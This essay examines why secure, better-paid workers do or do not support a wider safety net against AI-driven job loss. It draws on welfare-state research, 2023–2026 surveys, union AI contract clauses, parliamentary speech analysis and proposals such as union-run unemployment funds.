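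Rehm, Hacker and Schlesinger (2012), in *Insecure Alliances*, argue that support for the welfare state is broader and opinion less polarised when the people on low incomes are not the same people who are at high risk. Suppose that in a town of 100 workers, 30 are badly paid and 30 have insecure jobs. If the two groups are the same people, only 30 workers have a strong personal reason to want a safety net, compared with 60 if the groups don't overlap. According to a press summary, *Support for welfare depends on how secure we feel on our rung* (2012), the researchers examined attitudes in the United States and 13 other countries, and found that support tends to spread up the social ladder when the threat of unemployment does.

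*Does Job Insecurity Shape Policy Preferences?*, published in the Journal of Politics, describes an experiment in which researchers prompted people to think about their risk in the labour market. Participants felt less secure afterwards, but did not change their views on how generous unemployment insurance should be, how long it should last or how strict its conditions should be. A few sentences in a survey are much weaker than a redundancy notice, so the experiment doesn't show that real danger has no effect. But it suggests that warning secure workers about AI may frighten them without winning their support for a better safety net.

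### Insiders and outsiders

The economists Assar Lindbeck and Dennis Snower developed the theory of insiders and outsiders in the 1980s to explain why unemployed people don't get jobs by accepting lower pay. Replacing an employee costs money. If a firm would have to spend $8,000 to dismiss a clerk and train a new one, the clerk can demand up to $8,000 more than an outsider would accept. She gains from anything that makes her harder to replace, even if it keeps outsiders from getting jobs.

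Rueda (2005), in *Insider–Outsider Politics in Industrialized Democracies*, applied the idea to political parties. He defines insiders by how well protected their jobs are, and counts students among the outsiders. Insiders want strict rules on dismissal. They have less reason to want unemployment benefits, training or subsidised jobs, because they would pay much of the tax and some of the people helped might compete with them by accepting lower wages. When the two groups' interests conflict, he argues, left-wing parties side with insiders, partly because outsiders are less active in politics.

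The 1996 survey, which covered most of western Europe, only partly supports this. Outsiders were more likely than insiders to agree that governments should guarantee every school-leaver a job or training, but more than 70% of insiders agreed too. Far fewer in either group, between 40% and 54%, said they would pay more tax to create jobs. The two questions differ in other ways, but the mention of tax seems to have affected people's answers more than their own job security did.

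Rueda also studied spending in 16 rich countries up to 1995. He found no significant difference between left and right governments in spending on unemployment benefits, or on training and other help to find work. He had predicted this, but failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there isn't one.

Later tests have had mixed results. *Parties, Unions, and Activation Strategies* (Tepe and Vanhuysse, 2013) reviews eleven studies of spending on training and job-search help. Most found that the governing party made no significant difference, but two found that left-wing governments spent more. In the paper's own data on 20 countries from 1986 to 2005, left-wing governments spent no more overall than other governments, and less on creating jobs.

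Unions behaved less selfishly than the theory implies, or perhaps their self-interest also helped other workers. Tepe and Vanhuysse found that countries with larger and more strike-prone unions spent more on training and help with finding work, especially where the law gave workers little protection from dismissal. They think union leaders were responding to their members' fears. Members worried less than other workers about losing their current job, but in 16 of the 17 countries compared, they worried more about finding another.

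Bürgisser and Kurer (2019), in *Insider-Outsider Representation and Social Democratic Labor Market Policy*, raise a stronger objection. They classified every labour market reform in nine continental and southern European countries between 2000 and 2016, and found that governments often expanded training and other help for outsiders while weakening insiders' protection from dismissal. Across 19 countries, left-wing governments did more for outsiders where outsiders made up a larger share of their voters.

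A group's share of a party's votes depends on its size, its turnout and how many of its voters choose that party. Suppose 70 of 100 adults are insiders, 80% of them vote, and 40% of those voters choose the left. The other 30 are outsiders, 60% of them vote, and half of those voters choose the left. Outsiders then provide 9 of the left's 31 votes, or 29%. If outsiders grew to 45 of the 100 and nothing else changed, they would provide 43%, and a left-wing party that could once ignore their interests would have to consider them.

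Rueda's theory also fits American workers less well than European ones. An American programmer who earns $150,000 is well paid, but if her employer can dismiss her at will, she is not an insider in his sense. She has less job protection to defend, so she has less to lose from supporting outsiders. However, she is also unlikely to have a union to represent her.

### Not knowing who will lose

*Resistance to Reform* (Fernandez and Rodrik, 1991) shows that a majority vote can reject a reform that would benefit most voters. Its example is free trade, but the same arithmetic applies to a fund that retrains people before AI changes their jobs.

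Suppose 100 people vote on such a fund. The 40 juniors each know they would gain $2,000. Of the 60 seniors, 20 would gain $2,000 because their jobs are going to change, and 40 would lose $2,000 in tax. If every senior knew which group she was in, the fund would pass by 60 votes to 40. If no senior knows, each has a one in three chance of gaining $2,000 and a two in three chance of losing it, an average loss of $667. All 60 seniors then vote no, and the fund fails even though it would have left the 100 people $40,000 better off in total.

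Uncertainty can also lead workers to approve a scheme that most of them later oppose. Suppose there are 90 seniors, of whom 20 would gain $3,000 and 70 would lose $667. If nobody knows who will gain, each expects to gain about $150, so all of them vote yes. When the 70 later discover that they are paying for others, they may repeal the scheme. Fernandez and Rodrik conclude that uncertainty favours the status quo, because voters can repeal a reform they regret but don't learn who would have gained from one they rejected.

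This asymmetry is probably weaker for AI. Layoffs will show which seniors needed help whether or not the fund exists, so voters who reject it in 2027 could change their minds in 2030, though the help would then come late. *Resistance to Reform* (2004), a comment in the same journal, also disputes the bias, arguing that once a reform exists, people move into the activities it rewards and then vote to keep it. For example, someone might choose a risky first job because wage insurance exists, then vote to keep the insurance.

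Fernandez and Rodrik also assume that voters care only about their average gain. This simplifies the argument about trade reform without distorting it much, but insurance is worth buying because people don't know who will lose. The theory therefore better explains why secure workers might reject retraining, which may not help them, than why they might reject unemployment benefits.

### The cost of organising

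Even workers who want protection may not campaign for it. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that large groups often fail to pursue a shared interest because each member gets the benefit whether or not she helps to win it. If a new law were worth $300 a year to each of 10 million office workers, together they would gain $3 billion a year. But if an evening of campaigning takes $50 worth of one worker's time and hardly changes the chance of success, she is better off staying home and hoping others campaign. Five employers who would each pay $200 million in extra tax, however, would have a strong reason to hire lobbyists.

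Secure workers may be free riding, which means leaving others to do the work of winning a benefit they would all share. Fernandez and Rodrik mention free riding as a standard explanation for why policies that benefit a few people at the expense of many survive. It also helps to explain why unions bargained for their members and seldom for everyone. A union can collect dues from the workers its contract covers and see whether they join a picket line, but it can't collect dues from people who will be looking for a first job in 2032.

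The incentive to free ride doesn't always stop people from acting. Millions of people vote, although one vote almost never decides an election, and union federations have campaigned for laws that also cover non-members. Olson's argument is also about action, so it explains little about opinions. Answering a survey takes almost no effort, so a worker may sincerely tell a pollster that she wants better unemployment insurance and never do anything to get it. If the time and money needed to organise were the main obstacle, we would expect widespread support with little campaigning, whereas if low personal risk were the main obstacle, we would expect the support itself to be missing.

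### Support that follows a job loss

The most direct evidence about timing comes from Margalit (2013), which used four surveys of the same national sample of Americans between July 2007 and March 2011 to track how each person's views changed with their circumstances. Losing a job made people 22 to 25 percentage points more likely to support more welfare spending. A large fall in income had a much smaller effect. Job losers' views on unrelated subjects such as global warming did not shift similarly, so the change was probably not a general move to the left.

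Republicans and independents changed their minds much more than Democrats did. Many Democrats already supported more spending, but that explains only part of the difference. When people found new jobs, their support fell significantly, more often among those on the right. Margalit interprets the change as a response to an immediate need rather than a lasting change in beliefs. He reports that Linna Marten found much the same in Sweden, where people who had recently found work again held views similar to those of people who had never lost a job.

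Support for government help fell among Americans overall during the worst recession in decades. Margalit suggests that people who kept their jobs worried more about deficits and future taxes. Because they were the large majority, a small fall in their support could outweigh a large rise among the unemployed. If one worker in ten lost a job and support in that group rose by 24 points, overall support would rise by 2.4 points. A fall of 3 points among the other nine in ten would more than cancel that.

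These results explain why political demand for protection tends to come after the losses and may not last. But they don't prove that secure workers can't support it earlier. The surveys asked about government help for the needy and the unemployed, which many Americans associate with the poor, not about insurance that respondents might one day claim themselves. A study of job loss also doesn't show how views change among people who never found a first job.

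Other people's job losses can also affect support for public welfare. Sachweh, of Goethe University Frankfurt, compared three countries after the financial crisis. In Britain, people who had lost their own jobs wanted more public welfare. In Sweden, wanting more was linked instead to job losses among people they knew, and in Germany there was no clear pattern. Sachweh takes the results as support for the view that concern for others, as well as self-interest, shapes what people want from the welfare state.

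### Why some secure workers support protection anyway

A secure job makes losing it less likely but doesn't reduce the loss if it happens. Experienced American men who lost jobs in mass layoffs lost 1.4 years' earnings even when the economy was strong, which would be $168,000 for the senior on $120,000. A $20,000 benefit would replace about an eighth of that. Her fear of losing her job is therefore a better reason to want earnings-linked benefits or wage insurance than a flat payment, and the company fund calculation supports the same conclusion.

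Family can change this calculation. Suppose a senior has a daughter in a junior job at the same company. Together they pay $2,200 into the fund and, at a 1% risk, get $2,200 back on average. A parent who cares as much about her daughter's income as her own therefore breaks even, and if she dislikes risk at all, she is better off with the fund. She also has a reason to care about hiring freezes that her own job doesn't give her. But if the daughter can't find a first job, the fund pays her nothing, so the parent would do better to support an allowance for new jobseekers.

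Some people support protection because they think it is fair. Moene and Wallerstein note that voters may care about people without earnings, and in their model this altruism raises the benefits that wage earners want. The General Motors strikers who wanted better treatment for temporary staff may be an example. Fairness probably has more influence when the cost is low. A jobseeker's allowance for new entrants, at about $60 a job, would cost the average worker far less than the senior worker loses in the company fund.

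Secure workers may also worry that cheap juniors will undercut them. Rueda points out that some labour market policies can protect insiders' wages, because outsiders with an income to live on search less hard for work and compete less with insiders. An allowance that lets a graduate turn down a job at $30,000 makes it harder for an employer to replace a $60,000 worker with her. Hiring subsidies make it easier, because they make beginners cheaper. A senior who wanted only to protect her own pay would prefer the allowance.

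A future shortage of experienced staff is a weak personal reason for secure workers to protect entry-level jobs. If an accountancy firm hires no juniors for five years, it will later have few people ready to replace its retiring partners, which is a serious problem for the firm and its clients. But an experienced 35-year-old accountant would face fewer rivals and could ask for more money. She might still want juniors to do routine work or support her in managing a team, though software can now do some of the routine work. Employers and professional bodies probably have more reason than individual senior workers to pay for training.

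### If AI raises the risk for high earners

Each explanation gives a different answer about what better-placed workers would do if AI threatened their jobs too.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Low personal risk | High earners support shared insurance once their risk rises, unless lower-paid workers' risk rises much faster |
| Insiders and outsiders | They first seek severance and protection from dismissal for themselves, and turn to training and wider benefits where they can't get these |
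| Uncertainty about who will lose | Insurance is most popular while nobody knows who is safe, and loses support as people find out |
| Cost of organising | Opinion changes more than behaviour, except where a union or professional body already exists |
| Own job loss | Support jumps among those laid off, especially conservatives, and fades as they find work |

Seniors' support for the company fund depends less on how much AI threatens them than on how much it threatens them compared with juniors. Suppose the seniors' risk of losing their jobs rises from 1% to 5% while the juniors' stays at 10%. Each senior pays about $2,120 and gets back $1,000 on average. But with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 and $60,000 left after a job loss, the cover is worth about $2,750 to her, so she supports the fund. If the juniors' risk rises to 30% at the same time, she pays about $4,940 and opposes it again.

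American evidence is mixed on whether AI will widen support for protection. Occupations exposed to AI pay more than average, so across the economy the risk has shifted toward better-paid workers, which Rehm and colleagues would expect to widen support. Within those occupations, though, the losses have fallen mainly on the youngest and worst-paid workers. Moene and Wallerstein's results also depend on lower-paid workers facing at least as much risk as better-paid ones. If AI put better-paid workers at greater risk, their model would no longer imply that inequality reduces support, and high earners, who can afford more insurance, might want the most.

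Even then, secure workers would mostly want insurance against losing a job. A 45-year-old lawyer cannot become a first-time jobseeker, so a higher risk of losing her job gives her no personal reason to pay for an allowance for people who have never worked. Her support would have to come from concern for her children's prospects, a sense of fairness, or a political bargain that put both kinds of protection in the same bill.

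## Do better-paid workers now support wider protection, or campaign for it?

Better-paid workers don't seem to want wider protection more than other workers do, and there is little sign that they are campaigning for it. In surveys from 2023 to 2026, many of them expected to gain from AI, and they favoured training over cash as a way to help other people. Unions do most of the campaigning. Their new agreements on AI mainly protect people who already have a job, though a few protect the post itself, whoever fills it next.

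### What better-paid workers expect from AI

Surveys measure three things that people often confuse: whether a worker's job is exposed to AI, whether she uses AI every day, and whether she fears AI will take her job. A lawyer could easily have an exposed job and use AI every day, yet expect it to make her richer.

Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive advocacy group, and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,533 Americans in the workforce in June 2026 for *AI at Work* (2026). About 80% of graduates used AI at work at least occasionally, while half of those without a degree who earned under $50,000 never did. Among graduates, 46% thought AI would improve their own job, as did four in ten people earning more than $100,000, compared with 19% of people with a high school education. Only 5% of high earners expected AI to replace their job, against 10% of those earning less than $50,000. But about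 two thirds of workers expected AI to make work worse in general, with little variation by income or education.

Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, seems to find the opposite. In a survey of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, 40% of white-collar workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years, compared with 29% of manual and service workers. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey.

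The two results conflict less than they appear to. White-collar workers include clerks and sales staff, many of whom earn less than $50,000. "Somewhat likely within ten years" is also much weaker than saying that AI will replace your job. And Indian respondents worried more about automation than people elsewhere, and 84% of them had white-collar jobs, so including them probably widens the gap between white-collar and other workers.

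Workers who expect to lose a job to AI also don't always expect to be worse off. Jacobs found that, among people who expected AI to replace their own job, between 44% and 54% of those who mainly valued purpose, company or status at work thought AI would be good for the number of jobs in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for the pay. A programmer who expects to lose her present job but find a better one has little reason to campaign for longer unemployment benefits.

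### Exposure, fear and use

Lall (2026) connects this optimism to politics in *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence*. Using existing data and an original experiment in Western Europe, Lall finds that people in occupations more exposed to AI are less supportive of redistribution. They are also more likely to support the mainstream right, and less likely to support left-wing parties or the populist right, which increasingly favours welfare spending. Lall's explanation is that these workers expect AI to raise their income much more than their risk of unemployment. They would then pay more tax towards a safety net but be hardly more likely to use it.

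Exposed jobs are mostly well-paid office jobs, and well-paid people tend to support redistribution less anyway, so part of the pattern may have little to do with AI. The pattern also predates much of the evidence that young workers are losing out, since Lall published a first version of the result in August 2025.

People who fear AI hold different opinions from people whose jobs are exposed to it. In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked more than 27,000 people in 27 countries whether AI was likely to take over their job or job opportunities within five years. About 35% said it was, and the share was much the same at every level of education. Across countries, it ranged from about 20% in Estonia and Austria to more than half in Turkey and South Korea. The survey also asked which policies people would support to deal with new technology at work. The figures below adjust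 for differences in education, income, age, sex and job security.

| Policy | Support among people who fear AI will take their job | Support among people who don't |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on robots | About 60% | About 47% |
| Basic income | About 55% | About 50% |
| Better unemployment benefits | About half | Slightly fewer |
| Adult training | About 53% | Over 60% |

People who feel threatened are less keen on training than people who feel safe, perhaps because training takes time to help and they expect to need money soon. Richer people were more likely to support training and less likely to support basic income or better unemployment benefits, but they were about as likely as others to support a robot tax. Adults under 25 supported both training and unemployment benefits less than older people did, although many of them are trying to get a first job.

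Rising fear would probably change these totals only a little. If the share of people who fear for their jobs grew from 35% to 55%, and fear caused the whole gap between the two columns, support for a basic income would rise by 1 percentage point and support for a robot tax by less than 3.

Lall's result and the OECD's can both be right. If a third of the people in an exposed occupation are afraid and most of the others expect a pay rise, workers in that occupation may still, on average, lean against redistribution.

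Using AI seems to have a third effect. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, ran an experiment in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age people in Britain who had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone did three office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. They then asked everyone the same questions about jobs, AI and government.

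People who used ChatGPT were no more afraid of losing their jobs than those who did not. They were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as good for people like them or good on balance, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call it a serious threat or want the government to limit it. Even so, they were more likely to say the government should provide training for everyone who wants it. Their support for unemployment benefits and a job guarantee also rose, but these increases could be due to chance. Haslberger and colleagues think using ChatGPT made people worry about others more than about themselves.

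Among graduates, the only clear effect of using ChatGPT was greater support for training. People without degrees had been less supportive of government help, and using ChatGPT brought their views close to those of graduates. Men's support for unemployment benefits rose by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, while women's fell by about as much.

The participants were early users, and few of them had seen an employer replace anyone with a chatbot. The University of St.Gallen's summary of the research, *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025), warns that people may feel more threatened as AI improves and it becomes clearer who is losing. Self-interest could then influence their answers more.

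Both the OECD survey and the British experiment suggest that people who feel secure are more willing to support training for others than cash. Retraining has a mixed record, yet a government that followed the preferences of secure voters could easily spend most of its money on it.

### Who deserves help?

Graduates are among the people AI is most likely to keep out of a first job, but Americans are less willing to help them than to help other unemployed people. *Welfare State Deservingness in the Era of Mass Higher Education* (Diessner, Durazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from October 2024 in which 3,916 Americans compared pairs of imaginary workers and chose which one should get more income support from the government. Every worker had just lost a full-time job that paid $60,000 a year. The researchers varied the workers' age, sex, education and parents' social class at random.

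Having a degree lowered a worker's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points, from roughly 55% to 45%. Respondents also favoured women over men and older workers over younger ones. Parents' class had the largest effect. Workers from upper-class families were about 40 points less likely to be chosen than those from lower-class families, and about 20 points less likely than those from middle-class families. A 25-year-old graduate with professional parents therefore has several of the characteristics that reduced respondents' sympathy for an unemployed person.

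Graduates themselves were also less willing to help unemployed graduates. The main reason seems to be a belief that graduates find new jobs easily. The penalty for having a degree was more than twice as large among people who held that belief strongly. When the researchers told half the participants how computers and the internet had benefited graduates, the penalty grew by another 2.6 points. They left AI out of that text because its effects are less settled.

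These attitudes could change as graduate unemployment becomes more familiar. Diessner and colleagues note that nearly 37% of unemployed Americans had a four-year degree at the start of 2026, a record. In earlier research they review, people also judged claimants by their past contributions, such as a long working life. Someone who has never had a job would probably get less sympathy on that basis, but the experiment did not test this, as all the workers in it had held a job.

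### From opinion to a signature

Far more people want the government to act on AI than will sign a petition about it. In late 2024, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy about automation and AI for *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026). Among those who had read no political message first, 64% wanted politicians to intervene. About 43% of the whole sample said they would sign one of three petitions, calling for promoting the technology, protecting workers from it, or both. The researchers gave them a link to the real petition on Change.org, and about 3% signed.

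Out of 1,000 people, about 640 wanted action, 430 said they would sign something and 30 did. Free riding may explain part of this gap, but signing a petition takes only a few minutes, so the effort involved can't explain all of it. Some people probably said yes to be agreeable, and others may not have wanted their name on a public page.

Political speeches about AI might not help. Some participants first read a statement from a fictitious politician. A pessimistic statement that promised to protect workers raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points. An optimistic or balanced statement reduced willingness to sign a petition by about 3 points. Battiston and colleagues suggest this is one reason parties have been slow to make AI a major issue.

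The study finds that highly skilled workers were slightly less pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs, but it doesn't show whether high earners sign less often than other people.

### Who is campaigning?

Unions are doing most of the visible campaigning, and one at Yale University is objecting to the hiring freeze itself. Local 34-UNITE HERE's *Artificial University* describes the experience of the 3,933 clerical and technical workers the union represents there. It warns of "passive automation", in which an employer gives AI the work of people who quit or retire instead of hiring replacements. In a membership survey in March 2025, ahead of talks on a 2027 contract, 29% of 2,455 respondents said their department was using AI or automation. One fundraiser, who used to draft and revise emails to donors, now mostly arranges rooms and equipment for events. An advertisement for a union job in the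 same office asks for experience with the university's AI tools, so beginners already need skills that current staff learned at work.

The union says its membership has begun to shrink fast, but it doesn't show how much of the fall is due to AI. It also has a selfish reason to object to empty posts and fight for people who haven't been hired yet, because fewer members means less money from dues and a weaker threat to strike. If 4% of its members left each year and Yale replaced none of them, it would have about 3,200 members after five years, a loss of more than 700 without any layoffs. *Yale labor unions push for AI protections* (Glesby, 2026) reports that the university's approach to AI has alarmed its unions about the future of human work there.

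Other campaigns involve public employees and health workers. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario public sector unions push for AI protections at bargaining table* (2026), two large Ontario unions, OPSEU and CUPE, have brought AI clauses into their contract talks, but an arbitration ruling suggests that employers are resisting. MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente’s AI labor deal* describes how the American health care company has agreed to include workers' views in its decisions about AI.

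Some of the labour movement's demands would also help people outside unions. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published in November 2026, argues for laws such as the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form unions. The think tank produces the series it belongs to with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation. The first paper in the series recommended wider eligibility for unemployment insurance (UI). The Center for American Progress's *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership is sometimes not enough, and recommends bargaining that sets terms for a whole industry. Those terms would also cover workers at firms without a union, but only once they had been hired.

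There is no good evidence that high earners outside unions are organising for a wider safety net. Young software developers have lost more work than most, but their senior colleagues have no prominent campaign for better unemployment insurance or help with first jobs. Neither do the professional bodies of lawyers or accountants. Some campaigning may go on in private, through donations or meetings with politicians, but the visible campaigns mostly come from clerical staff, teachers, nurses and government employees. These workers are better placed because they have a union, and many of them are not highly paid.

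### Do the new contracts cover people who haven't been hired?

Most of the recent clauses would let an employer reduce its workforce by leaving vacancies unfilled. The teachers' union federation AFT (2026) has collected examples from American colleges, along with some state laws. The table compares several of them with the agreement at Kaiser Permanente and one at a Washington bookshop, reported in the Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause*.

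| Agreement or law | What it promises | Does it protect jobs for future recruits? |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern Illinois University, 2026 | No layoffs or lower-grade appointments as a direct result of generative AI | No, because the university can leave posts empty |
| City University of New York, 2023–27 | A member of the instructional staff teaches every course | Yes, as long as the university offers the course |
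| Solid State Books, 2026 | AI may support human labour but not replace or displace it | Perhaps, if leaving a post empty counts as replacement |
| Kaiser Permanente | Workers' views count in decisions about AI | Only if workers press for it |
| Oregon State University, 2024–29 | A joint committee discusses generative AI | Only if the committee takes it up |
| Brown University postdoctoral researchers, 2025–29 | Notice and discussion of AI policies that affect working conditions | No |
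| New York State law on automated decisions | Protects the rights of "existing employees" of the state | No |
| Illinois law on college teaching | AI can't be the only teacher of a course | Yes, as long as the college offers the course |

The clauses that protect newcomers require staff to do the work. The City University of New York (CUNY) can't give a retiring lecturer's course to a chatbot, because a staff member has to teach it. Eastern Illinois University's clause covers only layoffs, so the university could stop replacing lecturers who leave. The clause also applies only to layoffs that are a "direct result" of AI, which would be hard to prove.

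Even the stronger clauses leave gaps. CUNY could combine two classes of 30 students into one of 60 and need one lecturer instead of two. The bookshop's clause covers only seven people, few of whom are likely to be high earners. But staff at the national office of the union, the UFCW, supplied the wording, so it could appear in much larger contracts.

Unions were already protecting current members first when containers reached the docks. It is too early to say whether that has changed. The examples AFT chose are successes, and most workplaces have no union to bargain over AI.

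### What parties say in parliament

Politicians rarely propose compensating people who lose work to AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They used keywords to find speeches about AI, then a language model to identify and classify those that also discussed work. The model's relevance judgments matched a human reader's in about 98% of the cases they checked. They found 5,317 relevant speeches, and even in 2026 these made up less than 1% of all speeches.

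Investment and help with adopting AI made up 55.2% of the responses speakers mentioned. Regulation and restriction accounted for 21.8%, training for 20.6% and compensation for 2.3%. Compensation included unemployment benefits, redistribution, shorter working hours and basic income. The model could record at most two responses per speech, so compensation was mentioned at most about 245 times in 1.5 million speeches.

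Parties disagreed mainly about whether AI is a threat. About nine in ten radical left speeches with a clear view described AI as a threat to work, and these parties mainly called for regulation. Conservative, liberal and Christian democratic parties mostly described AI as an opportunity and favoured investment. Social democrats mentioned threats and opportunities about equally but leaned towards investment, while greens split evenly between investment and regulation. The radical right took much the same position as the mainstream right, although other research has found that workers at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right. Parties in government were more positive about AI than parties in opposition.

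The 2.3% figure slightly understates interest in helping workers, because Chueri and Törnberg count robot taxes as regulation even though a government could spend the money on benefits. Their data also end before the American bills of August 2026, including Greg Casar's plan to tax AI and create public jobs. Speeches are also an imperfect guide to what a party would do with a majority. Still, if compensation were winning votes from well-paid workers in exposed jobs, politicians would probably talk about it more often. Lall's results suggest that those workers lean towards the mainstream right, which talks mostly about adopting AI.

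### Should benefits go only to people in need?

A means-tested allowance for first-time jobseekers would match the sympathies that Diessner and colleagues found, because it would exclude most people with well-off parents. But it would also remove one of the few personal reasons better-paid workers have to support an allowance. For example, a lawyer on $150,000 would pay tax towards the benefit, but his son couldn't claim it even if he was unable to find a first job.

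Limiting help to graduates whose occupations AI has damaged would cause the opposite problem. The lawyer's son would qualify, but voters tend to think graduates need help less than other unemployed people do. Diessner and colleagues also cite European research finding that middle-class people support means-tested benefits only when they think the recipients deserve them. A general allowance for new jobseekers would cover both graduates and school-leavers, so voters would not have to choose between them.

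Some people would still oppose giving cash to people who haven't worked. In the OECD survey, people who thought that many claimants don't deserve their benefits were less likely to support unemployment benefits or a basic income, and more likely to support training and robot taxes. Requiring claimants to search for work might reassure some of these respondents, but the survey didn't test that.

Funding the allowance with a tax on AI might also lose less support among high earners, since income made no clear difference to people's views of robot taxes. That may be because few high earners expect to pay such a tax. Some might change their minds if firms passed it on through higher prices or lower pay.

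### Linking benefits to earnings

People seem to judge a replacement income relative to their own pay. Jacobs asked workers what share of their current salary they would need as a guaranteed income to leave their job. The typical answer was about 80%, counting the fifth of workers who refused even 120%, and household income made no clear difference. At that rate, a junior on $50,000 would want $40,000 and a senior on $120,000 would want $96,000. The question was hypothetical and concerned leaving by choice, so the answers are weak evidence of what people would accept after a layoff. But they suggest that a flat $250 a week would mean very little to the senior.

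Earnings-related benefits would appeal more to the senior worker but leave out new entrants, so one solution is to combine them with help for new entrants in a single law. Suppose Congress raised the weekly cap on unemployment insurance (UI) by $200 and also created a jobseeker's allowance. If she lost her job and claimed UI for 15 weeks, she would get $3,000 more. Assuming a 1% risk of losing her job, $60,000 left for the year if she did, and a coefficient of risk aversion of 2, the higher cap is worth about $114 a year to her.

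If 2% of workers claim each year and half of them earn enough to gain from the higher cap, the cap would cost about $30 a worker and the allowance about $60 a job. The senior worker would pay $90 for cover she values at $114. With the allowance alone, she would pay $60 and get nothing.

Ron Wyden's draft bill pairs the two this way. Congress could drop the allowance to save money and keep the rest, because the people who would lose it have the least bargaining power.

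### Funds that unions run

Denmark, Sweden and Finland attract secure workers another way, through voluntary unemployment insurance funds that unions set up and the state subsidises. This is called the Ghent system, after the Belgian city that began subsidising union benefits early in the twentieth century. Workers have to join a fund before they lose a job, so even those who feel safe have a reason to sign up. Many join the union too.

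The Ghent system depends on the subsidy. Sweden raised the funds' fees sharply in 2007, and from 2008 it charged more to funds whose members had higher unemployment. Hundreds of thousands of people left the funds, and union membership fell from 77% of employees in 2006 to 71% in 2008. Sweden also has a large fund just for graduates. When each group pays for its own unemployment, as the senior staff in the imaginary company would have liked, people in safe professions no longer share the cost of unemployment in riskier ones.

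Hertel-Fernandez wants to bring part of this model to the United States under the name Solidarity Insurance. The government would certify unions and worker centres, which help workers without a union, to run their own funds. A worker who lost her job could choose the state scheme or one of these funds, and her payroll contributions would follow her. The fund would pay her benefits, help her find work and arrange training. Employers, workers and the federal government would finance the funds, which could also charge members more for extra services. He hopes that dealing with a union after losing a job would lead more people to join one. Union membership has fallen from about a third of American workers in the mid-twentieth century to about a tenth.

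In a poll by the Center for Shared AI Prosperity, which published his article, at least half of voters supported the idea after hearing arguments for and against it. That is encouraging, but this is one poll, from an organisation promoting the plan.

His version would probably attract fewer secure workers than the Nordic one. A Dane has to join a fund while she still has a job, whereas an American would choose one only after losing hers, when she no longer has a workplace to organise. A high earner might join earlier if a fund topped up her benefits above the state's cap, but she would then have less reason to care whether the state scheme was any good.

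People who have never worked also have no payroll contributions to bring to a fund, but an American fund could admit new graduates, as Danish funds do, if the federal government covered their benefits. Unions would have good reason to recruit them, because someone who joins at 22 may pay dues for 40 years.
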